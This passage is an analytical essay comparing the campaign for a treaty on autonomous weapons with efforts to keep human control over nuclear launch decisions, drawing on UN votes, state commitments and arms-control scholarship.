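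In December 2025, 164 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, while only 118 voted the same day for the one on AI in nuclear command. Much of the difference comes from America's NATO allies, which rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence and hesitate to vote against Washington on nuclear matters. By this measure the autonomous weapons campaign has far more support, but the nuclear campaigners have got more of what they want from the states that own the weapons at issue.

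### Did the nuclear promise cost less?

A promise is easier to get than a treaty, so the fairest comparison is between promises. By that measure, the campaign against autonomous weapons did at least as well. In November 2012, ten years before the joint nuclear promise, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch had published its first report on the subject two days earlier. The guiding principles of 2019 had the support of every member of the convention, including eight of the nine nuclear-armed states. One of those eight, Israel, has never made a comparable promise about its nuclear weapons.

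These commitments had much the same weaknesses as the nuclear ones. Goose told the campaigners in 2013 that the directive was a "note of caution" and that senior officials could override its limits. Governments did not define "appropriate" for conventional weapons or, later, "critical" for nuclear ones.

The nuclear promise was also easier to make because fewer states had to agree to it. Britain could make it alone in a strategy document, and two allies could join it in a paper that nobody else had to approve. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons need every member to agree. The nuclear-armed states also failed to reach agreement at the 2026 NPT conference, where they needed a common text with everyone else.

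Still, a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict governments much more than the nuclear promise does. The nuclear promise mostly described existing practice, and it concerned a decision that a government hopes never to make. An army that uses drones makes thousands of targeting decisions a month. In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish the attack by itself is much more useful than one that crashes. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Most of those drones still have human operators, but a treaty requiring them would limit what armies could do next.

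When states first discussed autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, Britain was the only one to publicly oppose a ban, arguing that existing law was enough. In 2022 it became the first nuclear-armed state to promise human control of its nuclear weapons. Despite changes of government, it still believed that new treaties on military AI were unnecessary.

States seem to care more about how much a commitment would inconvenience them than about which weapons it covers. If nuclear-armed states cared especially about keeping machines away from nuclear weapons, they should have been willing to accept some inconvenience to prove it, but none of them voted even for voluntary reporting in 2025. Similarly, the main military powers accepted general principles on autonomous weapons but refused binding limits.

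States' reluctance to give up weapons only partly explains why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. The 130 states that want one could sign it among themselves, and most would lose little because they make few such weapons. They have kept negotiating in Geneva because they want Russia and the United States to be bound as well.

### Why some causes find a campaign

The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why campaigners adopt some causes and pass over others that seem just as serious. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. For weapons, they included Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. If these gatekeepers took up a problem, smaller groups, donors and governments followed. The gatekeepers considered how serious a problem was, but also who was proposing it and how taking it up would affect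 their relations with other groups.

Autonomous weapons were one of her cases, and the campaign's history fits her argument well. ICRAC made most of the right arguments in 2009 without success. Thirteen months after Human Rights Watch and its partners met in New York, 117 states had agreed to hold talks. The arguments had barely changed, and no autonomous weapon had caused a scandal.

Her account also helps to explain why nobody built a campaign on nuclear launches at the time. The gatekeepers of nuclear disarmament had just united behind a ban on the weapons themselves, and those of the robot campaign could leave anything nuclear to them. Neither network was clearly responsible for a problem that lay between them. Pugwash, PAX, Article 36 and the Women's International League belonged to both networks, but for a decade they did not carry the idea from one to the other, although Carpenter's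 theory might predict that they would. This may be because they had to divide a small staff between two large campaigns.

The theory explains much less about what happens once a cause has been adopted. The campaign against autonomous weapons won the support of every important gatekeeper, but there is still no treaty. The nuclear promise of 2022 was made without a campaign behind it. A commission created by Congress first put it on the American agenda, and Carpenter was not writing about such bodies. Governments can apparently adopt an idea that suits them without activists' approval.

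### Where the landmine model fits badly

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer asked why the campaign had stalled. Sauer had been involved in it himself, having endorsed ICRAC's Berlin text in 2010. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and concluded that the campaigners were copying a strategy that had worked against a different kind of weapon.

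Campaigners against landmines could hold one up, photograph the people it had maimed and ask a general whether it was really worth having. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often by changing the software, so nobody can photograph it and a ban has to define it. In 2021, autonomous weapons also had hardly any known victims, and armed forces expected the technology to be extremely useful. Rosert and Sauer thought emphasising civilian casualties was also risky, because better sensors might one day remove that objection. They advised the campaign to reconsider its forum, its message and the kind of rule it was asking for.

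The campaign has since done some of this. It now asks for a mixture of bans and regulations built around human control, and its allies have used the General Assembly as well as Geneva. The lack of victims is also less of an obstacle now. Activists say that drones have already attacked targets by themselves in a few conflicts, according to ABC News. None of this produced a mandate to negotiate in 2026. Rosert and Sauer could fairly reply that the campaign's allies had still not left the one forum where Russia has a veto, whereas supporters of a landmine ban left it in the 1990s.

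Their argument explains the nuclear case less well, because AI in nuclear command fits the landmine model even worse than autonomous weapons do. It is secret software that has never hurt anyone, and it serves a weapon that its owners consider essential. If a poor fit with the model were the main obstacle, the nuclear campaigners should have achieved less than the campaign against killer robots. They got their promise because governments saw little value in letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The landmine campaigners won in the same way, by persuading enough generals that they could do without the mines. A campaign's success seems to depend more on how useful the thing it wants to ban is than on whether that thing is an object or a function.

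The choice of forum matters differently for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear launch decisions. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to rules on autonomous weapons are increasingly ready to pursue them outside the convention. He thought this would depend on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 achieve anything. The precedent is the Oslo Process, in which willing governments wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without the main military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many countries that might otherwise buy them, and it might make other countries more embarrassed to use them.

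No similar route exists for nuclear launches. If none of the nine nuclear-armed states signed a treaty against letting machines launch nuclear weapons, it would bind only countries that have no such weapons of their own, and members of the TPNW have already renounced them entirely. The nuclear campaigners therefore have to persuade the nuclear-armed states, which helps to explain why they spend so much time on official promises and private talks.

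### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built them into laws and institutions. Organised groups of experts can start arms control by giving rival governments a shared understanding of a danger. Complicated systems have accidents that nobody predicted, so a promise of "meaningful human control" will often be inadequate.

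The second lesson applies fairly well to the nuclear promise. Specialists on a commission in Washington proposed the promise, and Chinese and American experts had been meeting for five years before their presidents adopted a version of it. During the Cold War, scientists at Pugwash meetings had similar conversations about missile defence before the superpowers agreed to limit it in 1972.

But the campaign against autonomous weapons had experts too, and more of them. Thousands of AI researchers signed the 2015 letter, and governments have listened to technical briefings in Geneva for more than a decade. The experts broadly agreed on the danger, yet the governments that mattered did not conclude that a treaty would make them safer. The experts Maas describes can explain a danger to a government, but they cannot make it prefer restraint. In 1972 each superpower feared the other's missile defences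 enough to give up most of its own, whereas Russia and the United States each now seem to fear falling behind in autonomous weapons more than they fear the weapons themselves.

His first lesson has so far had little chance to be applied in either field. A treaty with meetings, reports and deadlines for destroying stockpiles strengthened the norm against landmines. The nuclear promises have no institution behind them. The Geneva talks are an institution of a sort, but they have spent thirteen years discussing what they should decide.

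The third lesson is that human control, even if campaigners win it, may not by itself make a system safe. Maas relied on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that when a system's parts affect one another quickly and in ways nobody fully understands, small faults combine, and the operators may make things worse because they misread what is happening. The theory describes a nuclear warning system well, and perhaps a swarm of drones even better.

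The person making the decision may still be useful. The officers who cancelled the false alert of June 1980 had some time and a second display to consult. A soldier supervising fifty drones has no time and no second display, and a president on Blair's schedule has only a little time and few ways to check the warning.
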